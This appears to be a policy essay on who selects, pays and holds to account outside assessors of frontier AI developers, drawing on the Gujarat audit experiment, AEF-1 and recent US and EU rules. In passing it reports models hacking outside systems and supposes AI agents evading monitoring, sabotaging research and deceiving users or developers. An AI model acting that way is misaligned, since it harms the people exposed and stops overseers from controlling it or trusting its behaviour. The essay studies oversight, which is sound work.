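An assessor under no financial pressure may still be answering a question that the developer chose. OpenAI's September list of what it wants assessors to test is one example. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This has an advantage, because a specific claim can be proved wrong. But the developer also writes the claims, so a danger it makes no claim about may get no attention. Assessors could reduce this problem by publishing the claims they think the developer should have made.

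Personal ties are harder to judge because they often come with useful knowledge. Someone who recently left a developer knows which records exist and which questions its staff would rather avoid. She may also have friends there, own its shares or hold a grudge against it. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave few people who understand how these companies work, so most policies ask people to disclose their ties and exclude only those with the worst conflicts.

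### Who pays for the work

METR has traditionally relied on donations and taken no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and free computing. Under its conflict-of-interest policy for personal ties, staff write down every potential conflict and what the person with the conflict contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the full account would trust the assessment materially less. This test can catch ties that no checklist mentions, but METR applies it to itself.

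When donors rather than developers fund evaluators, the question is whether the evaluators are independent of their donors. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that support the evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and has long been concerned about AI. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies paid for a group called "Cleaner Futures" to inspect oil companies.

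The comparison makes a fair point about public trust, but Bak-Coleman documents ties without showing that any of them changed a finding. It is also unclear what kind of report such donors would want. A donor with shares in a developer might prefer a mild report, while one who fears a catastrophe might prefer an alarming one, and some donors may fit both descriptions.

If assessors could not accept money from developers, only organisations with generous donors could afford to take part, and there may be too few of them for the work. Anthropic's largest arrangement so far is paid. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm would test and red-team Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest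 at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluation.

Anthropic funds the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. That admission is unusually candid, and Anthropic could hardly have created a government fund by itself, but it could have asked other developers to contribute to a common pool before making its own arrangement permanent.

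The fee may be less of a problem than Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic and Accenture formed a joint business group to sell services built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe for companies to use, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues sell and depend on. Accenture has a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). It is therefore not tied to one developer, but it has an interest in businesses buying AI.

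Accenture is large enough that it could afford to lose Anthropic's fees. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, or 0.3 per cent of Accenture's yearly revenue of around $70 billion. Faculty is much smaller and would presumably feel such a loss far more. A non-profit that works with only two or three developers is exposed in a different way, because losing access to one of them could end a large part of its research.

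The table compares these arrangements with the position of a researcher who has only an ordinary account.

| Assessor | Who selects | Who pays | Who sets the question | Who controls future access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear for the embedded team; METR has relied on donors | Unclear | Anthropic |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves staff | Transluce's funders; OpenAI covers computing and workspace | Agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI |
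| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Broad areas announced jointly | Anthropic |
| Researcher with an ordinary account | Nobody | Her employer or funder | The researcher | The developer, which can close the account |

### AEF-1 and the open letter

Some evaluators have tried to turn independence into conditions that readers can check. The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, is a coalition of twelve research organisations, including METR. In December 2025 it published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for a third-party evaluation. An evaluator can fill in the accompanying checklist and publish it with a report, as METR did with its *Frontier Risk Report*.

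Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The checklist's prompts include whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the words "at the same time" leave a large gap. A person who left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it or is discussing a job there can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that one of METR's evaluators had been discussing a job with Anthropic during the November assessment of its research, and that METR had still answered no to the question about simultaneous employment.

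His source for the job talks was METR's own list of disclosures. METR deserves credit for disclosing the conflict when the checklist did not require it, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have completed the same checklist and left the talks out. AEF-1's general rule on disclosing conflicts arguably covers a job offer, but people are more likely to forget or excuse a conflict that no checklist question covers.

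Bak-Coleman's other objections concern competitors, relatives and future access. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow Goodfire to do the work. The announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and minority investors often have little. Still, a competitor's stake could give an assessor a reason to judge a developer too harshly, or make the developer reluctant to share secrets with it.

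A rule used by American heart associations might suit such cases. An expert with ties to a company that sells a competing drug or device may join the discussion of a guideline, but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI assessor with a similar tie could contribute evidence and leave the final judgement to colleagues. This would keep scarce expertise available without asking readers to ignore the conflict.

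Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access. No disclosure rule could do much about that fear, because almost every invited assessor has it and readers would learn little from seeing them all disclose it. The remedy has to change who controls access.

The Forum went further on 18 September 2026, in an open letter about embedded assessment. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

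1. Assessors should be independent and control their own reports. No AI developer should own or govern them, they should have no other significant commercial business with developers, and they should accept no reward that depends on their findings.
2. Each developer should host several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with its employees.
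3. Assessors should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, with narrow and time-limited redactions, and be able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Developers should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions. Assessors need protection from lawsuits and funding that will continue if a developer dislikes their work.
5. Assessors should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

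Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on the same day. On a plain reading, Accenture fails the condition on other commercial business because it sells services built on Anthropic's model. The signatories included leaders of organisations that also do this kind of work, such as Transluce and FAR.AI, and the condition would exclude some of their largest potential competitors. Their interest is a reason to examine the rule on its merits, but accountants have long dealt with the problem it addresses, and people may understandably hesitate to criticise a company that does a lot of other business with their employer.

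More importantly, none of the letter's five conditions stops the developer from choosing its assessors. Requiring several organisations makes it harder to pick only lenient ones, and secure funding makes losing an invitation less damaging to an assessor, but a developer could meet every condition and still not invite its harshest critic back. The signatories described their list as incomplete and called for somebody to standardise and enforce such conditions.

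### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence of what happens when a company can no longer choose and pay its auditor comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. Each plant used to choose its auditor, negotiate the fee and pay it, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client to a more lenient one.

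Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to test a change to this system, as described in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee, so the plants no longer controlled their pay. Technicians also back-checked a random sample of plants by returning to repeat some of the measurements, and the auditors knew this could happen. In the second year, the researchers tied part of the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

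Repeat measurements at plants audited under the old system showed that the audits were unreliable. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, when about 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if they had decided that the plant should pass and then chosen a plausible number.

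Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical variation among plants. The reductions came mainly from the plants that had polluted most. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations. Gujarat made random assignment part of its official audit scheme in 2015.

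This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers assigned plants at random, so cleaner or more honest plants couldn't have chosen the new system. But they tested the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement would have come from, for example, adding back-checks while letting plants keep choosing their auditors.

### What carries over to AI

The incentive is similar in both industries. A developer that selects its assessors and controls their future access can reward leniency, even unintentionally. If a neutral body chose the assessors, they could publish unwelcome findings without reducing their chances of further work. Pooled funding would give paid assessors the same protection.

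The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system along these lines for the United States. A clearinghouse under government oversight would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. The fees would be optional, though, and the developers with the most to hide would have the most reason not to take part. An essay in Tech Policy Press instead uses Germany's TÜV organisations, which began by inspecting steam boilers, as a model and argues for building trusted inspection bodies before a disaster happens.

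A developer could start back-checking without a new institution by keeping the exact version of the model that outsiders tested and letting a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. The first team would have a reason to be careful, and readers would learn whether the results were repeatable. This would work well for questions with definite answers, such as whether a known attack still gets past a safeguard.

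The approach used in Gujarat would work less well for judgements about overall risk. The auditors there measured a physical quantity and compared it with a legal limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, partly because the technology changes so fast. If two assessors disagree about whether a model might deceive its developer, no second measurement can show who is right. Paying assessors for accuracy could then do harm, because in practice it would mean paying them to agree with each other.

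The small number of qualified assessors is another obstacle. Suppose six organisations can assess whether a model deceives its developer. A competitor of the developer has invested in one, two employ people who recently left the developer, and a fourth is busy. A neutral body could choose only between the remaining two, and whichever it chose, only the other could check the assessment. Each would have a reason to be lenient when checking the other, because their roles might soon be reversed.

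Even if a neutral system had only two assessors to choose from, it would prevent the developer from rewarding the more lenient one. But a shortage of assessors makes it difficult to dismiss a poor one or apply strict rules on personal ties. More trained people would therefore help with independence as well as with the amount of testing. This complicates the case against Accenture, whose arrangement with Anthropic falls short of the letter's conditions but may train some of the people a neutral system would need.

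The size of the effect in Gujarat probably does not carry over to AI assessments. Many auditors there were selling passing grades, and some almost certainly did not visit the equipment they reported on. METR has published criticism of the company that hosts it, and most specialist evaluators chose the work because they are worried about AI. Their biases are likely to be subtler, such as giving a familiar company the benefit of the doubt or looking harder for evidence of dangers they already expect. The experiment also took place under a regulator that required audits and could punish plants. An AI developer can usually decline to be assessed, so a neutral body could assign assessors only to companies that agreed to it.

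### People who need no invitation

Researchers who test a released model without being invited depend on its developer much less than invited assessors do, but the developer can still close their accounts or threaten legal action. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarises a 2024 paper in which legal and technical researchers examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outsiders who did such testing in good faith.

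Much of the problem lay in the companies' terms of service, which prohibited users from getting around a model's safeguards and made no adequate exception for people testing whether the safeguards worked. A researcher who showed that a chatbot would help plan an attack could therefore lose her account. In July 2023, many AI companies had promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Some rewarded people for reporting security flaws, but few encouraged research on safety.

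The paper proposed that developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in support. They noted that people who test ordinary software for security flaws already had promises from companies, established customs for disclosing flaws and some protection from the US Department of Justice.

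Developers have since created more ways to take part with permission, such as OpenAI's biology bounties. But permission for selected people is not a safe harbour for everyone, and other researchers still faced the old risks in 2026, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

Reporting a flaw has also become somewhat easier, though the reporting systems are inconsistent. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve systems and found that three let people report anonymously and nine allowed public disclosure. Anthropic's vulnerability form allowed both. Google's and OpenAI's equivalent forms allowed disclosure but not anonymity, which matters to researchers who fear losing their accounts. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed.

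Someone who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models has to report it to each of them. One reporting form had seven fields and another had 53. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that a researcher can write one report and send it to several developers, security bodies and public databases. They consulted 49 experts, including staff from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had security researchers try the form on real flaws they had found.

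For some flaws, a developer's promise would not be enough to protect a researcher. In many countries it is a crime to possess sexual images of children for any reason, so a researcher who discovers that a model can produce them may break the law by keeping the evidence, and no company can waive that law. Only one of the twelve systems had guidance on what to do in such cases.

Uninvited researchers can provide something like Gujarat's back-checks for models that are already public. If an invited assessor reports that a safeguard is strong and an uninvited researcher with a paid account defeats it a week later, readers learn something about both the safeguard and the assessor. But uninvited researchers cannot check what an embedded assessor says about a company's internal models or staff, and the developer has the most control over who can examine those.

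## Accountability: who must answer to whom

An embedded assessor may discover that a developer's monitoring has failed on a model nobody outside the company has used. Even if the assessor is independent, well informed and right, the developer may do nothing unless someone can make it explain itself and respond.

### What accountability requires

People often use "accountability" as a general word for good conduct. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complains in *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability* that it has become a synonym for other contestable ideas such as responsiveness. He wanted to find out whether the European Union had too little accountability, which nobody can measure when the term is so vague.

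Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), therefore uses a narrow definition. Accountability is a relationship with five elements:

- There is an actor, the person or organisation whose conduct is in question. In AI safety this is usually the developer.
- There is a forum, to which the actor must answer. Bovens (2005) allows this to be a particular person, an agency, or something less tangible, such as God for devout Christians or the general public for public managers.
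- The actor has a duty to explain and justify what it did. A company that publishes a report because it chooses to has no such duty, since it could have kept quiet.
- The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, so it doesn't have to accept whatever account the actor prefers to give.
- The actor may face consequences, such as a fine, a dismissal or a lost contract. They don't have to follow every time, but they must be possible.

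Suppose a tester reports a way past a model's safeguards and the developer releases the model anyway. The developer is accountable to a state's attorney general for that release if the attorney general can demand the company's reasons, obtain the test records, decide that the release broke the law and seek a fine. The attorney general needs the power to ask questions to avoid depending on the company's own version of events, and the power to seek penalties to act on a finding that the release was illegal.

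Under this definition, an accountable developer might still make a terrible decision and then explain it fully, and a very careful developer might not be accountable. Accountability matters because outsiders usually can't tell which developers are careful, and because a company that expects to explain itself has another reason to take care.

### Three things that resemble accountability

Transparency lets people see what a developer did, but does not oblige the developer to answer them. When OpenAI released GPT-5, for example, it disclosed that it had not finished fixing a jailbreak that British government testers had found. Readers of the disclosure had no right to see the evidence for OpenAI's decision and no way to delay the launch. Accountability can also exist with little transparency, as when a bank's supervisor questions its directors in private and restricts its business.

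An assessor can be independent of a developer without the developer being accountable to anyone. A researcher who pays for an ordinary account, chooses her own question and publishes the answer is about as independent as anyone can be, but the developer can still ignore what she finds.

Responsibility means having a task or a duty. An engineer whose job is to read a monitoring system's alerts every night is responsible for reading them, but she is not accountable if nobody ever asks whether she did. Bovens (2007), in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance*, points out that Dutch has separate words for the two ideas, *verantwoordelijkheid* for responsibility and *verantwoording* for accountability, although both come from the word for answering.

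### The possible forums

Most outside findings go first to the managers who asked for the assessment. They can question the assessor and order a repair the same day. But these managers often made the decisions being criticised, so they would be judging themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On that account, the warnings reached people who could have acted on them but were free to disregard them.

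A board of directors can hold a chief executive to account, including by dismissal. But it depends heavily on managers for information, and it is responsible for the company's success as well as for safety. Directors also vary in their independence. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can choose the directors who would judge his decisions.

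Any customer can stop buying from an AI developer, and a bank or hospital about to sign a large contract can also ask hard questions first. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it, whether the assessors had the right expertise, and which safeguards they examined or left out. Someone with a $20 subscription is unlikely to get answers to such questions.

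Investors have stronger rights to information than customers do, but mainly about risks to their money. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and a clear warning helps to protect them if investors later sue, but it does not oblige them to reduce the risk. Investors who read the warning and buy anyway are accepting a risk that also falls on people who own no shares.

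Governments can question developers on behalf of those people, though in the United States they have often done so with the developers' agreement. EY, the accounting firm, reports that several leading developers voluntarily agreed in May 2026 to give CAISI access to their models before release, and that a presidential order in June formalised the opportunity for such reviews. CAISI may learn a great deal this way and give a company its blunt opinion, but under a voluntary agreement the developer can stop cooperating. OpenAI has argued for a larger public role. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions", partly to promote accountability.

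The general public is the least definite of these forums. People can judge a developer from published reports and criticize it, and companies do respond to embarrassment. But nobody in particular has the right to ask a follow-up question, and the company does not have to reply. Bovens doubts that such arrangements always amount to full accountability, because the relationship is often unclear and the forum may lack the power to judge and punish. The public usually needs a body such as a legislature, court or regulator to act for it.

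Almost none of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe sit on a developer's board, invest in the company or are among its large customers. A developer may therefore answer well to its directors, shareholders and clients without answering to most of the people it puts at risk.

### When a developer rejects a finding

The choice of forum matters most when an evaluator reports a serious problem and the developer disagrees. Desai describes a case in which an evaluator finds a grave security weakness in a model, and the developer disputes it or tries to narrow the assessment's scope. She says the evaluator must be able to stand by the evidence and describe the risk clearly. But in her account, the developer still decides whether the finding calls for more tests, repairs or limits on release.

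OpenAI has published more than most developers about where such a dispute would go. Suppose Transluce finds, during its pilot, that an internal model deceives users in a way that OpenAI's own tests don't detect. If its contact and the executives disagreed, Transluce could take the finding to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It could also go straight to the committee, which matters because the executives might have rejected the finding.

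OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could, with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general said the committee could require safeguards and could halt a release that was permissible under OpenAI's own risk thresholds. If the committee accepted Transluce's finding, it could force OpenAI's managers to act.

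Under the terms announced so far, the dispute would end if the committee sided with the managers, because Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee the foundation as a charity and could question its directors. But they would first have to learn of the dispute, and those terms don't give Transluce the right to tell them.

Anthropic's arrangement has a different weak point. Suppose METR concludes that Anthropic's monitoring would miss an AI agent sabotaging research, and that a risk report wrongly describes the danger as low. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could reject METR's view on their own, unless the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

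The trust could still respond by requesting another outside review, and because it elects some of the directors, it could in time change who sits on the board. These are strong powers for a body whose members hold no shares in the company, but they are slow to take effect, and it is unclear whether METR can bring a dispute to the trustees or must rely on them to notice it. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the trust's position is not completely secure.

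Unlike Transluce, METR could then publish its disagreement under the October terms, subject to narrow redactions. It did something similar in November, when it wrote that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July. Readers learned of the disagreement, but METR had no announced way to force a resolution, and Anthropic did not have to respond to METR or the public.

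A dispute about an internal model at OpenAI can end in a private meeting of a committee of directors, who have the power to act. At Anthropic, such a dispute can end in a public report, whose readers lack that power. OpenAI's committee is the better forum if its members are willing to overrule managers. If they aren't, Anthropic's arrangement is safer because a journalist or legislator might take up the matter.

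Charnock and colleagues also propose that the developer make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the assessors' recommendations and overseeing the response, so that no one can pass the responsibility to someone else. They propose that assessors take particularly serious or unresolved concerns to a government body when every other route has failed, a step they expect to come as embedded assessments mature.

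One reasonable objection to involving government is that employees will speak less freely to assessors who might report them to a regulator. Allowing assessors to go to the regulator only about grave problems that the board has already considered would reduce this effect. The board would also need a deadline for replying in writing, perhaps thirty days, because otherwise an assessor could not tell a slow answer from a refusal.

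### Who holds the assessors to account

Suppose an assessor reports in March that a developer's monitoring works well, and in April an AI agent evades it for two weeks. Someone should find out whether the agent was unusually clever or the assessor was careless. The developer has the records but may have little desire to question a favourable report, and readers can investigate only if the assessor published its methods.

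A financial auditor who signs misleading accounts can lose the right to practise, and investors may sue. AI assessors have no general licence that could be revoked for misleading work. METR discloses its staff's conflicts of interest, and evaluators can publish the AEF-1 checklist with their reports, but both the disclosures and the checklist are self-reported.

Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties before they start, use defined criteria, submit to independent quality reviews and, where appropriate, be accredited. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if customers came to expect accreditation. The proposal is still sensible, because it would make assessors answer to someone other than their clients. But an accrediting body might favour large firms with good paperwork over small research groups that are better at finding dangerous behaviour.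 Desai says that both technical evaluators and assurance professionals are needed, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

She gives one example of a combination, a joint service announced by the American accountants' association and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. The service pairs SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on how a company controls its systems and data, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

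It makes more sense to penalise assessors for hiding a conflict of interest, inventing a test result or giving in to a client than for reaching a conclusion that later proves wrong. If missing one danger could ruin an assessor, it would fill its reports with warnings about everything, and readers would learn little from them.

### The White House Accord

The most prominent voluntary promise on outside assessment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The same day, Trump told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

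Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from hacking into systems.
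2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company repairs any faults.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company deals with the problems they find.

The accord creates a forum in Bovens's sense, the board committee, and gives it a duty to see that the company acts. This helps outside assessors somewhat, because a report that goes to directors is harder for a product manager to suppress. But the committee is part of the company, and the published wording does not require anyone to send the outside assessor's report to the government or make it public, although the signatories say the four layers will give the public confidence.

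The accord also lets each company decide who counts as independent. Desai notes that it does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could therefore keep the promise by opening its offices to several critical research groups, and another by hiring a firm that helped design the controls.

Nobody can enforce the accord. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that broke a public promise might conceivably face a claim that its advertising misled customers, but that case would not settle whether its models were safe.

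Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". According to Basu, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Both descriptions are accurate, but the companies did not agree to answer to anyone outside for how they meet that responsibility.

Some signatories presented it as a first step. Amodei called it only "a start", and The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg using the same words. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

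### An industry standards body

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and write safety standards and best practices as models improve. The arrangement could become an industry standards body, but so far it is an agreement to hold talks. The companies have not announced who else may attend, how they will vote or what happens to a member that ignores a standard they have all approved.

Common standards would help accountability even if nobody enforced them at first. A forum needs a standard to judge developers against, and each developer now writes its own safety framework. If six companies agreed that monitoring must cover a certain share of their AI agents' work, for instance, an assessor could report that one had fallen short. Desai suggests that the signatories start with minimum qualifications for assessors, open methods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

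Companies would be writing the rules by which others judge them. They would tend to agree on whatever the least willing member could accept, and might then cite the standard as proof that they had done enough. The body could reduce these risks by giving votes to evaluators, independent scientists and people who speak for the public, and by publishing members' objections to failed proposals. To act as a forum itself, it would also need the power to investigate and expel members. Competing companies may be reluctant to grant that power, or too eager to use it.

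### Legal duties

A developer can withdraw a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unconditional commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. But it must obey a law until a legislature changes it or a court strikes it down. The European Union and three American states now have laws that bear on outside assessment, and they differ considerably in what they require of outsiders. Here they are beside the accord, as of December 2026.

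| Rule | Status | Who chooses the outsider | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026, voluntary | The developer | Nothing required in the published wording | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act | The developer | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed | For breaking the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
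| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No outside audit required | Safety framework and reports on new models | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | No outside audit required | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | The developer | Safety framework, reports on new models and an audit summary | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

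The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The Code requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock et al.). It makes exceptions for a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that looked early for qualified evaluators but found none. The second exception may matter a good deal while so few organisations can do these evaluations.

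Developers send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office, which can request information, seek changes and, since August 2026, impose fines. The office therefore fully meets Bovens's definition of a forum. But developers still choose the evaluators who supply some of its evidence.

California and New York rely on disclosure. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), such laws usually require developers to publish reports and governance frameworks, assess risks and report incidents. A developer that hires no outside assessor can comply with either law as long as it describes its practices truthfully. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature later amended it to resemble California's law more closely.

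Illinois went further. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it follows the California and New York template with several additions, chiefly a yearly audit. The audit applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue under it, even if the attorney general decides not to act, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

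The Illinois law also makes developers answer to the state government for events inside their companies. Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) says that large developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Transluce can publish nothing about these internally used models, so Illinois officials may hear about dangers that the public does not.

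According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law also creates confidential channels for employees who raise safety concerns and protects those who use them. An engineer who thinks a risk report is false could therefore raise the concern without relying on an assessor to pass it on. Assessors' own protection is less clear, since they usually work for someone other than the developer.

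All these duties concern very large harms. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as one involving, among other things, death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The audit would mostly not cover the danger that troubled OpenAI's well-being council, that a chatbot might encourage a lonely user to kill himself, even if this happened many times in separate conversations.

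### What a required audit adds

Illinois's law appears to supply what voluntary participation lacks. The developer must submit to an audit, the attorney general can judge it, and a fine may follow. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also sets rules for audit access, reporting, retention and publication. A developer can't cancel next year's audit because it dislikes this year's findings. This is a large improvement on participation by invitation, and it makes the developer accountable to the attorney general in Bovens's sense.

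However, the developer is accountable mainly for obeying the law's requirements. Charnock and colleagues quote the duty as an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Those requirements include writing a safety framework and following it, and the developer decides most of what the framework contains. Suppose a company has promised to test new models for biological risk "as appropriate", and skips the tests on an update it considers minor. An auditor may well find that the company complied, even if the update was dangerous. The EU's rule is more demanding in this respect, because its evaluators must examine the model itself.

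The company also picks the auditor. Gujarat's law required yearly audits too, and the auditors, whom the plants chose, passed most of the plants that broke the limit. Required audits can therefore do harm if they falsely reassure officials. The effect should be weaker in AI, because auditors of AI companies have more to lose from a scandal than a small engineering firm in Ahmedabad, and AI developers have more critics watching them. But the law still leaves auditors with an incentive to please the companies that choose them.

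In its public summary of an audit, a company might say only that an independent firm found it broadly compliant, whereas readers of METR's November assessment at least learned how much Anthropic had removed and that the removed material included most of the best evidence. If the attorney general can read the full audit report and question the auditor, the developer is still accountable, but to an official rather than to the public. Whether that is good enough depends on the office's expertise and its willingness to take on a very rich company.

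The fines alone won't deter such a company. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour. Illinois's maximum fine for a repeated violation is $3 million, while the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of revenue would be $300 million for the same company. If delaying a release by a week would cost the developer $50 million in sales, a $1 million fine would not change its decision, even if it were certain to pay. A finding that the company broke a safety law could cost it far more in lost contracts and lawsuits, but only if the finding becomes public.

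Yearly audits are also slow for this industry. A weakness that appears in February might not be in a report until the following year, after the developer has replaced the model. Illinois's incident reports are much faster, but they depend on the developer noticing an incident and recognising that it must report it.

The Illinois law still has value despite these weaknesses. A legislature could correct the main ones by letting the state choose the auditor from a qualified list, requiring the full report to go to the attorney general, and tying fines to revenue. The audit also supports the work of voluntary assessors, since a developer that makes a false statement to METR may later have to explain it to an auditor with legal authority.

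The required audit might displace better work. An accounting firm that checks documents once a year would meet Illinois's audit requirement, and would probably be cheaper and less troublesome than six METR researchers who talk to the staff every day. A developer under pressure to cut costs could let the embedded team's arrangement lapse in 2028 and still truthfully say that it had an independent audit.

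## Judging participation that has no public accountability

Illinois will not require outside audits of AI developers until 2028, and the White House Accord does not require its signatories to publish their assessors' findings. Readers who learn that outsiders helped make a model safe therefore often have only the developer's account, or a report that the developer had a chance to redact. How much either should reassure them depends on what the exercise was for and what the documents reveal about it.

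### Four purposes

An exercise with outsiders can serve four purposes, and each needs something different to succeed:

- Finding flaws: someone has to discover a fault and tell the developer.
- Improving the developer's decision: the findings have to arrive in time, and whoever makes the decision has to take them into account.
- Informing the public: people outside the company have to receive findings that they have reason to believe.
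- Giving affected people a say: those who would bear the risk, or someone they chose to speak for them, have to take part, and their views have to carry some weight.

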